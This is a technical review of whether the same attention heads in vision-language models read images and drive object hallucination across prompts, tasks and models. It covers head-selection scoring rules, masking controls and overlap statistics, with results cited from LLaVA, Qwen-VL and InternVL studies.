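# Do the Same Attention Heads Read the Image? Stability Across Prompts, Tasks, Layers and Vision-Language Models

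## Attention heads, image tokens and the claims to be tested

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about it, or give the coordinates of an object in it. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the model's input to another, and even a small model has about a thousand of them. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that a handful of heads account for most of the model's reading of the image. Others have reported that a handful make the model more likely to describe things that are not in the image. If both findings hold, an engineer can repair a model by editing only a few heads. The repair works only as long as those heads keep the same function, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

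### From image to text

Three parts turn a picture into a reply. A vision encoder converts the picture into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). A projector converts those vectors into the form the language model takes as input. The language backbone, a text model first trained without images, then processes these vectors together with the words. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, list the parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in much of the research on heads: the encoder from CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), a two-layer projector, and the text model Vicuna-1.5-7B.

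CLIP's encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each of the 576 squares into a vector called an image token. A tokenizer splits the prompt into words and pieces of words, and each piece becomes a vector of the same length as an image token. The model then joins the image and text tokens end to end in a single sequence. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024), inputs averaged about 650 tokens, 576 of them from the image, so image tokens made up nearly nine tenths of what the backbone processed.

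The sequence passes through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Each position has a running state, a vector that starts as the token's embedding. In each layer, the attention heads compute updates from the running states and add them to those states. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output to the state. After the last layer, the model converts the running state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next token.

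A position can draw only on itself and on positions before it, so image information has two routes to the answer. The answer's tokens can attend to the image tokens directly, or to the words of the question, whose running states already contain some information from the image. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Intervene-All-Paths* that largely different heads serve the two routes.

### What one attention head computes

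Each head has its own learned matrices, which produce three vectors from the running state at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $p$, the head compares the query at $p$ with the key at each position $j$ up to $p$, turns the match scores into weights, and uses the weights to mix the values:

$$A_{p,j}=\frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le p}\exp(q_p\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_p=\sum_{j\le p}A_{p,j}\,v_j$$

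Here $d$ is the length of the key vector, 128 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The denominator makes the weights sum to one. Suppose a head can attend to only three positions, two image tokens and one word, with scaled match scores of 2, 0 and 0. The weights are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head's image attention, the share of its weight on image tokens, is about 0.89.

An image attention of 0.89 means the head puts most of its attention on the two image tokens, but what it passes on also depends on their value vectors. If those vectors are close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing about the image.

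The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the running state. This is the same as adding a separate term for each head. Masking a head sets its output to zero, which removes its term without changing the other terms in that layer. Later layers still change, because they compute from the altered state. Each head has a layer number and a position within the layer, as in "layer 14, head 24". LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The 13-billion-parameter version has 1,600, 40 in each of 40 layers.

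### Object hallucination and three benchmarks

Object hallucination occurs when a model mentions an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, when the photograph showed no bench.

They proposed the benchmark CHAIR to count such errors in captions. Its sentence score is the share of captions that contain at least one invented object, and its instance score is the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. The bench caption scores 1.00 on the first and 0.33 on the second, because one of its three objects (person, phone, bench) is invented. CHAIR checks only the 80 object types labeled in the COCO image collection, and its scores change with the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination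 in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested the original LLaVA model with two prompts. "Generate a short caption of the image" gave a sentence score of 32.7%, while "Provide a brief description of the given image" gave 62.7% and longer captions.

Partly for that reason Li and colleagues built POPE, which replaces the caption with yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image (the adversarial split, usually the hardest). In the usual version, each split has 500 images with six questions per image. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share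 of present objects that the model confirms).

POPE has two known weaknesses. The first is label errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the images by hand and found wrong labels on 9.3% of the "yes" questions and 1.7% of the "no" questions. The second is that scores depend on how the evaluation code extracts the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak scored the same LLaVA-1.5-7B outputs with two readout rules, one of which compares two vocabulary entries that the model never produced in 9,000 questions. F1 on the adversarial split differed by 6.13 points between the rules. Five of the six hallucination-mitigation papers they surveyed report a smaller gain on that split, and none of the six states its readout. A gain of one or two points on POPE is thus weak evidence that editing some heads had any effect, unless the scores with and without the edit come from the same readout.

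RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate an object from a phrase such as "giraffe on left" by giving the coordinates of a box around it. The phrases came from a game in which one player described an object and the other had to click on it (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016, *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*). An answer counts as correct if the area where the model's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.5. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, found errors in 14% of the labels in RefCOCO's validation and test sets. These errors matter a lot when two methods differ by two points, but little when masking takes a model from above 80% to below 10%.

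### Two claims about a few heads

The first claim is that a few heads read the image. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose attention falls mostly on the image and gathers in one compact region. They converted the attention maps of the best few heads directly into bounding boxes, and three heads were enough. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, without retraining, this gave 86.5% on the RefCOCO validation set, against 87.0% for Shikra-7B, which was trained to output boxes. The attention of those heads therefore contains the object's location, but this doesn't show that the model relies on them when it answers.

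The strongest form of the first claim comes from Park, Choi and colleagues (2026). In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, they tested whether models rely on particular heads by masking them. They ranked heads by how much attention flows from the answer's tokens to the correct region, then masked the top 20, about 2% of all heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced accuracy on RefCOCO to roughly 7%, compared with 86.0% after masking 20 random heads. The same procedure broke grounding in all eleven models they tried.

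At least some "image-reading" heads may be general lookup heads that also work on images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) describes heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that find a relevant item in a very long input. Masking them destroyed retrieval of both text and images. The control masked random heads from the same layers.

The second claim is that a few heads drive hallucination. Yang and colleagues masked each of the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B in turn and measured how much more the probability of invented objects fell than that of real ones. The heads with the largest difference put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, compared with 1.35 times for heads at the other end of the ranking. Scaling down the first group's text attention lowered the hallucination rate in captions, and their best method cut it by a factor of up to 1.7. Raising the heads' image attention had no effect.

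That last result fits poorly with the simple explanation that a model hallucinates because it puts too little attention on the image. Similarly, Jayakumar and Thilak found that, over 3,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B put more attention on the image when its answer was wrong than when it was right, by about half a standard deviation. The evidence for the second claim is also narrower, since it comes mostly from one model, with a check on a second (MiniGPT-4), and from captions rather than short answers.

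### Three meanings of "the same heads"

Reports that heads "transfer" or "recur" can mean three different things, and a result for one of them does not settle the others.

*The same positions* means that two selections contain the same (layer, head) pairs. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, asked which heads attend to the right image when a prompt contains several. Layer 21, head 10 ranked first in both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a language backbone. A position has no meaning of its own, since nothing in training favours head 10 over head 11 for a given function. Agreement is therefore easiest to interpret when two models descend from the same pretrained weights. Qian and colleagues number layers and heads from 1, while Bi and colleagues number them from 0, and overlooking this difference can make two identical selections look unrelated.

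*The same attention behaviour* means that the heads attend to the same kind of thing, whatever their positions in the model. Two models with unrelated backbones may each contain heads that attend sharply to the object in question, but at different positions. This meaning is useful for understanding how vision-language models work in general, but of little use to someone who has a list of head positions.

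*The same causal effect* means that masking or editing the heads changes the output in the same way. Similar attention behaviour does not guarantee this. Park, Yu and colleagues ranked heads by where they attend, and separately by whether a small trained network could identify the right image from the head's output alone. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads appeared on both lists. Masking these shared heads lowered accuracy most consistently. Masking heads that attended correctly but passed on little had a weaker and less regular effect, and masking heads found only through their output lowered accuracy hardly more than masking random ones. A head can therefore keep its position and attention pattern in a new setting but contribute nothing there, for instance because image information reaches the answer by the other route.

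For anyone who edits heads, the third meaning is decisive, and the first is a practical requirement because they have to specify which heads to edit.

### What may change under an edited model

| What changes | An instance | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | a second draw of images with the same question | the weights and the prompt |
| Prompt | a caption request in other words, or multiple choice for yes/no | the weights |
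| Task | counting objects instead of drawing boxes | the weights |
| Vision encoder | InternVL3.5-8B instead of Qwen3-VL-8B | the pretrained language backbone, though not its later training |
| Size | LLaVA-1.5-13B instead of 7B | the general design; the grid of heads grows from 32×32 to 40×40 |
| Language backbone | LLaVA-1.6 on Mistral instead of on Vicuna | the 32×32 grid, but not the weights that fill it |

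The first row is the mildest test. Park, Choi and colleagues found that 5 to 10 labelled images gave nearly the same top 20 heads as 200. A selection that fails this test reflects its sample more than the model. The next two rows keep the weights fixed, so any change in the selected heads comes only from the input. In the last three rows the model differs, so the same head number may refer to a component with a different function.

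An edit to a running model usually consists of a list of head positions and an operation, such as halving those heads' attention to text. If the list is out of date, the code still runs without an error, because positions found in a 7B model all exist in the 13B model's larger grid, and positions found on Vicuna all exist on Mistral. Damage can be hard to spot in the output too. After Park, Choi and colleagues masked the heads that locate objects, the model still wrote well-formed boxes, but in the wrong places. Heads often serve several functions, as Yang and colleagues point out, so an edit that misses its target can also damage an untested ability.

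This can happen within a single model. Qian and colleagues ranked the heads that drive hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes/no questions, then on multiple-choice questions about the same images, and the two rankings had little in common. An engineer who tunes an edit on POPE's yes/no questions and then uses it in a product that offers multiple-choice answers may be editing the wrong heads.

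## How heads are selected, and why methods disagree

The scoring rule used to select a set of heads affects whether that set appears stable. Attention-based rules rank heads by where their attention weights fall. Effect-based rules rank them by how the model's output changes when a researcher switches a head off or replaces its output. Attention-based rules need little compute, because one run of the model gives the weights of every head. Effect-based rules come closer to measuring what matters to someone who wants to edit heads, but they usually need more compute and have limitations too.

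In the formulas below, $h$ is a (layer, head) pair and $l$ is its layer. $A^h_{p,j}$ is head $h$'s attention weight on position $j$ when it updates position $p$, and $\mathcal I$ is the set of image-token positions.

### Rules based on attention weights

The simplest rule adds up a head's attention to the image. Bi and colleagues did this for nine LLaVA variants on 5,700 questions from PointQA, a counting dataset in which every answer is a single digit. The short answer keeps the measurement clean, because the model has not yet written any words of its own that could draw attention away from the image. The totals varied too much from one benchmark to the next, though, so they added a concentration score, which is high when a head puts its weight on few tokens:

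$$C_h=1-\frac{H_h}{\log N},\qquad H_h=-\sum_{j}A^h_{p,j}\log A^h_{p,j}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens and $H_h$ is the entropy of the head's attention, a standard measure of spread. A head that attends to a single token gets 1, and a head that spreads its weight evenly gets 0. (The published formula gives base 2 for the logarithm in the denominator and no base for the other. Anyone who mixes base 2 with natural logarithms will get 0.31 for an even spread.) The final score combines both quantities with a term for depth:

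$$S_h=\sum_{j\in\mathcal I}A^h_{p,j}\,\bigl(1+C_h\,f(l)\bigr),\qquad f(l)=\frac{k}{l+\epsilon}+a\,e^{-bl}$$

The constants $k$, $a$, $b$ and $\epsilon$ are free choices. Because $f$ shrinks with depth, it gives heads in early layers a bonus, meant to offset their low concentration. The ranking therefore builds in a judgement about which layers matter. Layers are numbered from 0, so a very small $\epsilon$ would put the first layer's heads far ahead of all others.

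Kang and colleagues wanted heads whose attention marks the object that the prompt names. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 1,000 image-phrase pairs from the RefCOCO training set and measured each head's total attention from the last prompt token to the image. That token can draw on the whole phrase. They left out the first two layers.
2. They sorted the heads by their average total and cut the list where the curve bends most sharply, at 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
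3. For each pair, they noted the ten remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy.
4. They ranked heads by how often they appeared among those ten, and kept the top three as localization heads.

Spatial entropy measures whether a head's attention forms one patch or several. The procedure marks every image square with above-average attention and groups touching squares into clusters. With $P_i$ as the share of marked squares in cluster $i$, the entropy is

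$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$$

A single cluster gives 0. Three clusters of 6, 3 and 3 squares give 1.04.

Both criteria were necessary. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full procedure located 87.2% of the objects in the RefCOCO validation set. Heads chosen by attention total alone located 23.9%, and heads chosen by spatial entropy alone located 31.3%. Using both criteria but choosing heads separately for each image located only 67.4%. A head's attention can be compact but fall on the wrong object, and counting over many samples removes the heads for which this happens often. The procedure needs no labelled boxes, so it is easy to repeat on a new model.

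These two rules would select somewhat different heads even if the model were perfectly consistent, because one excludes the first two layers and the other favours them.

For their visual retrieval heads, Park and colleagues used the correct box. They measured attention from the output tokens, the ones with which the model writes the coordinates, to the image tokens that overlap the box. They also fitted their own rule and most earlier ones into a single formula. For a sample $s$,

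$$\Theta_h(s)=\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t\in Q_s}\ \Phi_{j\in K_s}\bigl[A^h_{t,j}\bigr],\qquad \bar\Theta_h=\Omega_{s}\bigl[\Theta_h(s)\bigr]$$

$K_s$ is the set of tokens that the head ought to attend to, here the image tokens in the box. The formula leaves three choices open:

- **$Q_s$, the tokens from which to measure.** These can be the words of the prompt or the tokens of the reply.
- **$\Phi$, the way to score one token's attention.** It can add up the weight inside the box, or it can give 1 if the single most-attended token lies inside the box and 0 otherwise.
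- **$\Omega$, the way to combine samples.** It can average the scores, or count how often a head ranks near the top.

The second choice can matter a lot for a single head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens inside the box and 0.3 to one token outside it. Adding the weights inside the box gives 0.35, while the all-or-nothing version gives 0.

Park and colleagues settled on output tokens, summed weights and averaging. The rules for text retrieval heads (which find a passage in a long text) and OCR heads (which find written words in an image) use output tokens, the all-or-nothing score and averaging. Kang and colleagues measure from the prompt, use counts, and replace $\Phi$ with spatial entropy.

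The resulting scores are small. In the four models Park and colleagues studied most closely, at most 4% of heads scored above 0.005, or half a percent of their attention. Only the ranking of heads is informative, and a threshold from one model has no clear meaning in another.

### Rules based on effects

Yang and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO images, marked each object word as real or invented, and then asked how probable each invented word would have been without a given head:

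$$E_h=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t:\;y_t\ \text{invented}}\bigl[P(y_t)-P_{-h}(y_t)\bigr]$$

$P(y_t)$ is the probability of word $y_t$ given the image, the prompt and the words before it, $P_{-h}(y_t)$ is the same probability with head $h$ set to zero, and $m$ is the number of invented words. The caption itself stays fixed. A high $E_h$ means that the head made the inventions more likely, but it may have made every object word more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the same quantity for real objects and subtracted it:

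$$E_h^{\text{contrast}}=E_h^{\text{invented}}-E_h^{\text{real}}$$

The subtraction changed the list of heads enough to affect how often captions included an invented object. Weakening the top 20 heads' attention to text reduced the share of such captions from 51.8% to 41.8% when the heads were selected by the plain score, and to 29.6% when they were selected by the contrastive score.

This rule takes a lot of compute because it needs many images and a separate run for each of the 1,024 heads. The ranking from 500 images had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from 1,000, and smaller samples agreed less well. The attention rule of Park and colleagues needs only 5 to 10 images, probably because the box specifies exactly where to measure, whereas a change in a word's probability reflects many influences.

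Qian and colleagues avoided the cost by estimating each head's effect from a single run. They took the running state $r_{l-1}$ at the current position, just before the head's layer, and converted it straight into word probabilities, as though no further layers remained. Then they added the head's output $o^h$ and converted again:

$$\Delta_h(b)=\log P(b\mid r_{l-1}+o^h)-\log P(b\mid r_{l-1})$$

The difference is the log-probability increase for the word $b$. Their text-to-text score is the average increase for correct words minus the average increase for wrong ones. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, they compared the right and wrong answers at the first token of the reply. For captions, they compared real and invented objects where each appears. A low score indicates a head that promotes hallucination, so the sign is the opposite of that in Yang and colleagues' score.

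The shortcut counts only what a head adds directly to the answer. Suppose a head in layer 10 passes on an object's location, and a head in layer 20 uses it to choose the word. Zeroing the layer-10 head would reveal its role, but its log-probability increase could be close to zero.

Qian and colleagues' image-to-text score is really an attention rule. It uses the first mention of each object, in the prompt or in the reply:

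$$S_h=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{present objects}}\ \sum_{j\in\text{region}}A^h_{p,j}\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{absent objects}}\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal I}A^h_{p,j}$$

The first term covers only the object's region, while the second covers the whole image. A head that puts 0.4 of its attention on the right region when the object is there, and 0.5 somewhere on the image when it is not, scores −0.1. The head may locate objects very well, but this rule would rank it below a head that ignores the image, while Park and colleagues' rule would rank it near the top.

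Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, compared two runs on the same image. In one run, the question contained a false premise about an object. In the other, it was neutral. They measured the model's leaning toward the false answer as

$$L=\log P(\text{false answer})-\log P(\text{true answer})$$

They then repeated the misleading run, replaced one head's output with its output from the neutral run, and recorded how far $L$ fell. If the false answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and the true one with 0.3, $L$ is 0.69. If the replacement brings both to 0.4, $L$ becomes 0 and the head scores 0.69. They averaged each head's score over 256 samples and called heads with positive averages driving heads and those with negative averages resisting heads. They describe the procedure as path patching.

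The neutral run is a better baseline than zero for excluding heads that only keep the grammar in order. Such a head behaves almost the same in both runs, so it scores close to zero, while zeroing it might damage the answer badly. But the result is narrower. The method needs paired questions and one-token answers, and the driving heads it finds are the ones that make the model accept a false premise. Yang and colleagues' heads contribute to inventions that the prompt didn't suggest. Both groups call their finding hallucination heads, but there's no strong reason to expect the two lists to match.

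He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, removed the image instead of the head. Their score is the distance between a head's output with the image and its output without it:

$$D_h=\bigl\lVert o^h(\text{image, text})-o^h(\text{text})\bigr\rVert$$

Some heads had a large distance because they became much more active once the image was gone, so a large distance does not always mean that a head carries image information. He and colleagues discarded a head if both its distance and its activity without the image were more than one standard deviation above the layer's average.

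They also chose heads separately for each image. When they instead selected heads from one sample and used them for all others, 44.7% of LLaVA-1.5 captions contained an invented object, compared with 33.3% with a fresh selection for each image and 49.7% with no edit. On LLaVA-NeXT, the fixed set raised the share from 29.1% with no edit to 37.0%. One sample is a poor basis for a fixed set, so these results don't rule out a stable list averaged over hundreds of images. They do suggest that a list from a handful of images is too noisy for this rule, though it is enough for the box-based attention rule.

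### Changing one choice at a time

Most comparisons between methods change the model, the data and the scoring rule together. Park and colleagues changed one element of their rule at a time, kept everything else fixed, and masked the heads that each version selected. The table gives the remaining accuracy on RefCOCO. Lower accuracy means that grounding depends more on the selected heads.

| Model (accuracy before masking) | Heads masked | Output tokens, summed, averaged | Prompt tokens instead | All-or-nothing score instead | Counting instead of averaging |
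|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (86.1) | 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| | 20 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (91.3) | 10 | 33.4 | 80.5 | 33.6 | 32.6 |
| | 20 | 20.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B (93.6) | 10 | 12.4 | 39.1 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| | 20 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (90.5) | 10 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 64.5 |
| | 20 | 32.0 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 37.6 |

A rule can select heads by their attention from the output tokens or from the prompt. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this choice makes little difference for sets of 10 or 20 heads. On Qwen3-VL-8B, however, masking 10 heads leaves 33.4% accuracy if they were selected by attention from the output tokens, and 80.5% if they were selected by attention from the prompt.

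The output-token version shows that the newer Qwen model still relies on a few heads for grounding, although less sharply. The prompt-token version alone would suggest that it no longer does, because masking ten heads lowers accuracy to 10.5% in the older Qwen model but only to 80.5% in the newer one.

Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens matters a great deal and the other two choices matter little. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but InternVL3.5-8B is an exception. With 20 of its heads masked, switching to the all-or-nothing score raised the remaining accuracy from 32.0% to 64.0%, while switching to prompt tokens raised it only to 45.7%.

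The number of masked heads also changes which rule looks best. With five heads masked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the output-token rule did the least damage of the four versions (79.3% left, against 56 to 63%). With 50 heads masked, the prompt-token rule did more damage than the output-token rule on both Qwen3-VL-8B (7.2% against 9.3%) and InternVL3.5-8B (10.4% against 17.0%). Perhaps both rules find many of the same important heads but rank them differently, so a short list misses heads that a long one includes. With 20 heads masked, pooling prompt and output tokens matched the output-token rule on three models and did less damage on Qwen3-VL-8B (29.9% left, against 20.4%).

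The choice of tokens matters because largely different heads serve the direct route from the image to the answer and the indirect route through the question's words. A rule that measures from the prompt therefore favours heads that load the image into the question's words, while a rule that measures from the reply favours heads that fetch from the image as the model writes. A bounding box probably needs the direct route more than a yes/no answer does. When Qian and colleagues blocked all attention from the reply to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions fell by only one to two points. Output-token scoring is a good default for boxes, but for yes/no questions it may pick heads that the model can do without.

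Park and colleagues also compared their visual retrieval heads with sets from earlier methods: localization heads, OCR heads, text retrieval heads, and heads that find evidence in long documents shown as images. In all four models, masking the visual retrieval heads lowered RefCOCO accuracy by far the most. The comparison tested only grounding, so OCR heads that barely affect bounding boxes may still be essential for reading a street sign.

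Kang and colleagues selected localization heads on RefCOCO too, and the attention of these heads gives the right box when extracted directly. Yet masking them did less harm than masking the visual retrieval heads, so the model seems to depend more on other heads when it writes its answer.

Two studies can disagree about stability without either being wrong. Park and colleagues chose heads by their attention to an object while the model wrote a bounding box, and masking those heads also lowered scores on seven question-answering benchmarks. Qian and colleagues chose text-to-text heads by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer's token, and that ranking changed when yes/no questions became multiple choice. A head that raises the probability of "yes" need not raise the probability of "B", so a ranking based on answer tokens is likely to change with the answer format even if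 the model finds the object in the same way each time. When comparing claims about stability, it helps to know whether each study selected heads by attention or by effect, from which tokens, and on what kind of answer.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention scores don't show what information a head passes on or whether later layers use it. Park and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation in their own rule.

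Some image tokens attract attention while carrying almost nothing about the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, converted the running states of image tokens into words at each layer. The states of tokens on a phone gradually turned into words such as "phone". Certain background tokens gave the same meaningless string at layer after layer ("kwiet" in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and still drew heavy attention. Chen and colleagues call them inert tokens, and propose to leave them out of the sum:

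$$\text{NHAR}_h=\sum_{j\in\mathcal I\setminus\text{inert}}A^h_{p,j}$$

They ranked heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without this filter, then strengthened the image attention of the chosen heads. Captions scored an F1 of 76.7 for the objects they mentioned with the filter, and 65.8 with plain total attention. Fewer captions contained an invented object without the filter (7.8%, against 18.2%), but judging by the lower F1, they also mentioned fewer correct objects. On POPE, the two choices differed by less than one point. Total image attention, which many selection rules use, is therefore a poor guide to which heads help with captions, at least in this model.

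The same problem arises with attention to text. Yang and colleagues' hallucination heads attend much more to text than to the image, but that pattern alone is not enough to identify them, because layer 31, head 4 of LLaVA-1.5-7B shows it too and has no influence on hallucination. Yang and colleagues suggest that this head may be a general language head that keeps the text fluent. They treat the text bias as a symptom and identify hallucination heads by their measured effect.

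Attention scores can still narrow down the candidate heads, but the evidence that a head matters comes from masking it. Park and colleagues' rule selects heads using attention alone, and masking those heads shows that they are essential.

### What zeroing a head proves

When accuracy collapses after masking, the model needed at least some of the masked heads to give those answers on those inputs. This is stronger evidence than any attention map, but any further conclusions depend on the controls.

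Masking selected heads may lower accuracy partly or wholly because removing any 20 heads can hurt, so the useful measure is how much more accuracy falls than when random heads are masked. In LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, masking 20 random heads lowered RefCOCO accuracy from 85.8% to 77.8%, while masking the visual retrieval heads lowered it to 5.0%. Random heads from anywhere in the model are a weak control, however, because selected heads often cluster in certain layers, and some layers are more fragile than others. Bi and colleagues drew their random heads from the same third of the model as the selected heads. In two 7B LLaVA models, masking the top 20 heads of the first third lowered POPE accuracy by 28 to 30 points, while masking 20 random heads from those layers lowered it by 2 to 4 points.

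**The model may have stopped answering properly.** In LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy was 85.5% with the top 20 early heads masked and roughly 30% with the top 30 masked. A model that could no longer use the image would still get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing. A score of 30% suggests that many replies were no longer a usable "yes" or "no", which makes it hard to say that these heads specifically read the image. Park and colleagues checked for this problem by counting replies that did not parse as a box, and such replies stayed rare.

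**Zero may be an abnormal value.** A head's output is almost never exactly zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero gives later layers a state unlike those in training. The usual check is to replace the output with its average. Yang and colleagues found that zero and average values ranked heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Jiang and colleagues tried average values while the model was generating text and rejected them because the output became unstable. These findings are compatible, because the ranking can be robust to the choice of replacement even if the edited model is not. Yang and colleagues changed one head at a time and measured the probabilities of words in a fixed caption, whereas Jiang and colleagues changed dozens of heads at once and let any disturbance build up from word to word.

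To guard against this problem, Jiang and colleagues selected heads by swapping in outputs from the neutral question, then tested them with a different method, zeroing them on 500 new examples. In all five models, zeroing driving heads lowered the hallucination rate, zeroing resisting heads raised it, and zeroing random heads left it nearly unchanged. An artefact of either method would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The selected heads still varied with the sample. When they split their samples into halves and selected the top 30 heads from each, the halves shared on average 79.6% of the driving heads and 64.7% of the resisting heads.

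**A head can be important even if masking it alone has little effect.** In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the top visual retrieval head lowered RefCOCO accuracy from 86.2% to 85.1%. Masking the top five lowered it to 79.3%, and masking the top ten lowered it to 9.7%. The heads apparently compensate for one another, so any rule that zeroes one head at a time, including the one Yang and colleagues used, can underrate every head in such a group. Two studies of the same model could then select different heads from the same group, and their lists would look unstable even though the group had not changed.

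**Zeroing heads can show that the model needs them, but not that they are enough.** The model can't place its boxes without the visual retrieval heads, but it may depend just as heavily on heads that process the prompt's words or on feed-forward layers that turn a location into digits. An engineer who wants to strengthen a function rather than remove it has to test that edit directly.

For a new model, a reasonable procedure is to rank heads with an attention rule, measured at the tokens where the product's replies draw on the image, and then to mask the top 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each of these tests needs a comparison run that masks the same number of random heads from the same layers, and a count of malformed replies. With as many as 3,328 image tokens, the ranking took Park and colleagues 2.3 to 4.9 seconds per image on a single 48 GB graphics card, depending on how the software computed attention,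 so the masking runs take most of the computing time.

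## How to compare two sets of heads

To test whether a head set is stable, a researcher ranks the heads under two conditions, such as two datasets, and compares the lists. The comparison needs more than one measure, because two rankings can correlate almost perfectly and still share none of their top 20 heads. Each measure also needs a reference value, because even unrelated lists overlap a little.

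### Shared positions and the chance level

Top-k overlap is the number of heads that rank in the top k on both lists. If a model has $M$ heads and the lists are unrelated, each head on one list has a $k/M$ chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is $k^2/M$. That is 0.51 for the top 20 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.7 for the top 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. The 35 to 47 heads that Park, Yu and colleagues found on both their attention list and their output list are therefore four to five times the chance level, although more than half of the heads on each list are missing from the other.

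The hypergeometric test gives the probability that two random lists share at least $x$ heads:

$$P(X\ge x)=\sum_{i=x}^{k}\frac{\binom{k}{i}\binom{M-k}{k-i}}{\binom{M}{k}}$$

Two random lists of 20 heads out of 784 share no head 59% of the time, one head 32% of the time, and three or more only 1.2% of the time. An overlap of three heads would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level, although the other 17 heads in each list differ. The test can show that two lists are related, but not how closely, which an engineer who wants to reuse a list needs to know.

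The Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads on either list. For two lists of length $k$ that share $x$ heads,

$$J=\frac{x}{2k-x}$$

The Jaccard index gives lower figures than overlap for the same agreement. If two sets of 20 heads share 15, their overlap is 75% but their Jaccard index is 0.60. The index's chance level is about 0.01 for the top 20 of 784 heads, and it rises as the sets take up more of the model. A score therefore can't be judged without a figure for random sets of the same size. For example, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies circuits, the sub-networks of text models that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It reports an instability score, built on the mean Jaccard index, of 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

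### One model, two datasets

Park, Choi and colleagues publish the top 20 visual retrieval heads of four models on five benchmarks, so anyone can recount the overlaps. One example is the pair of lists for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCO and RefSpatialBench, which were made with the same scoring rule. RefSpatialBench consists of 100 phrases that identify objects mainly by their spatial relations.

| k | Shared heads | Jaccard index | Shared heads expected by chance |
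|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The lists share 15 of 20 heads, about 30 times the chance level. Random lists would overlap this much with a probability of around $10^{-23}$. But the overlap ranges from 25% (at k = 4) to 100% (at k = 1) depending on the cutoff k, so a single value of k can make the agreement look much better or worse than it is. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) reports a similar dip in Qwen3-VL-8B between head rankings from strips of comic panels and from strips of COCO photos. The two rankings had the same top head, but their overlap fell to 33% at k of 3 to 8, then levelled off at 80 to 85% from about k = 40.

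In the worked example, the first 12 heads on each list also appear on the other. The unshared heads are at ranks 13, 15, 18, 19 and 20 on RefCOCO, and at 13, 14, 16, 18 and 20 on RefSpatialBench. A fixed cut-off by itself causes some of this disagreement, since a tiny change in score can move a head from rank 20 to rank 21. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with this problem in image classifiers by including a component only if it is selected often enough across many altered versions of the data, and by abstaining on borderline cases.

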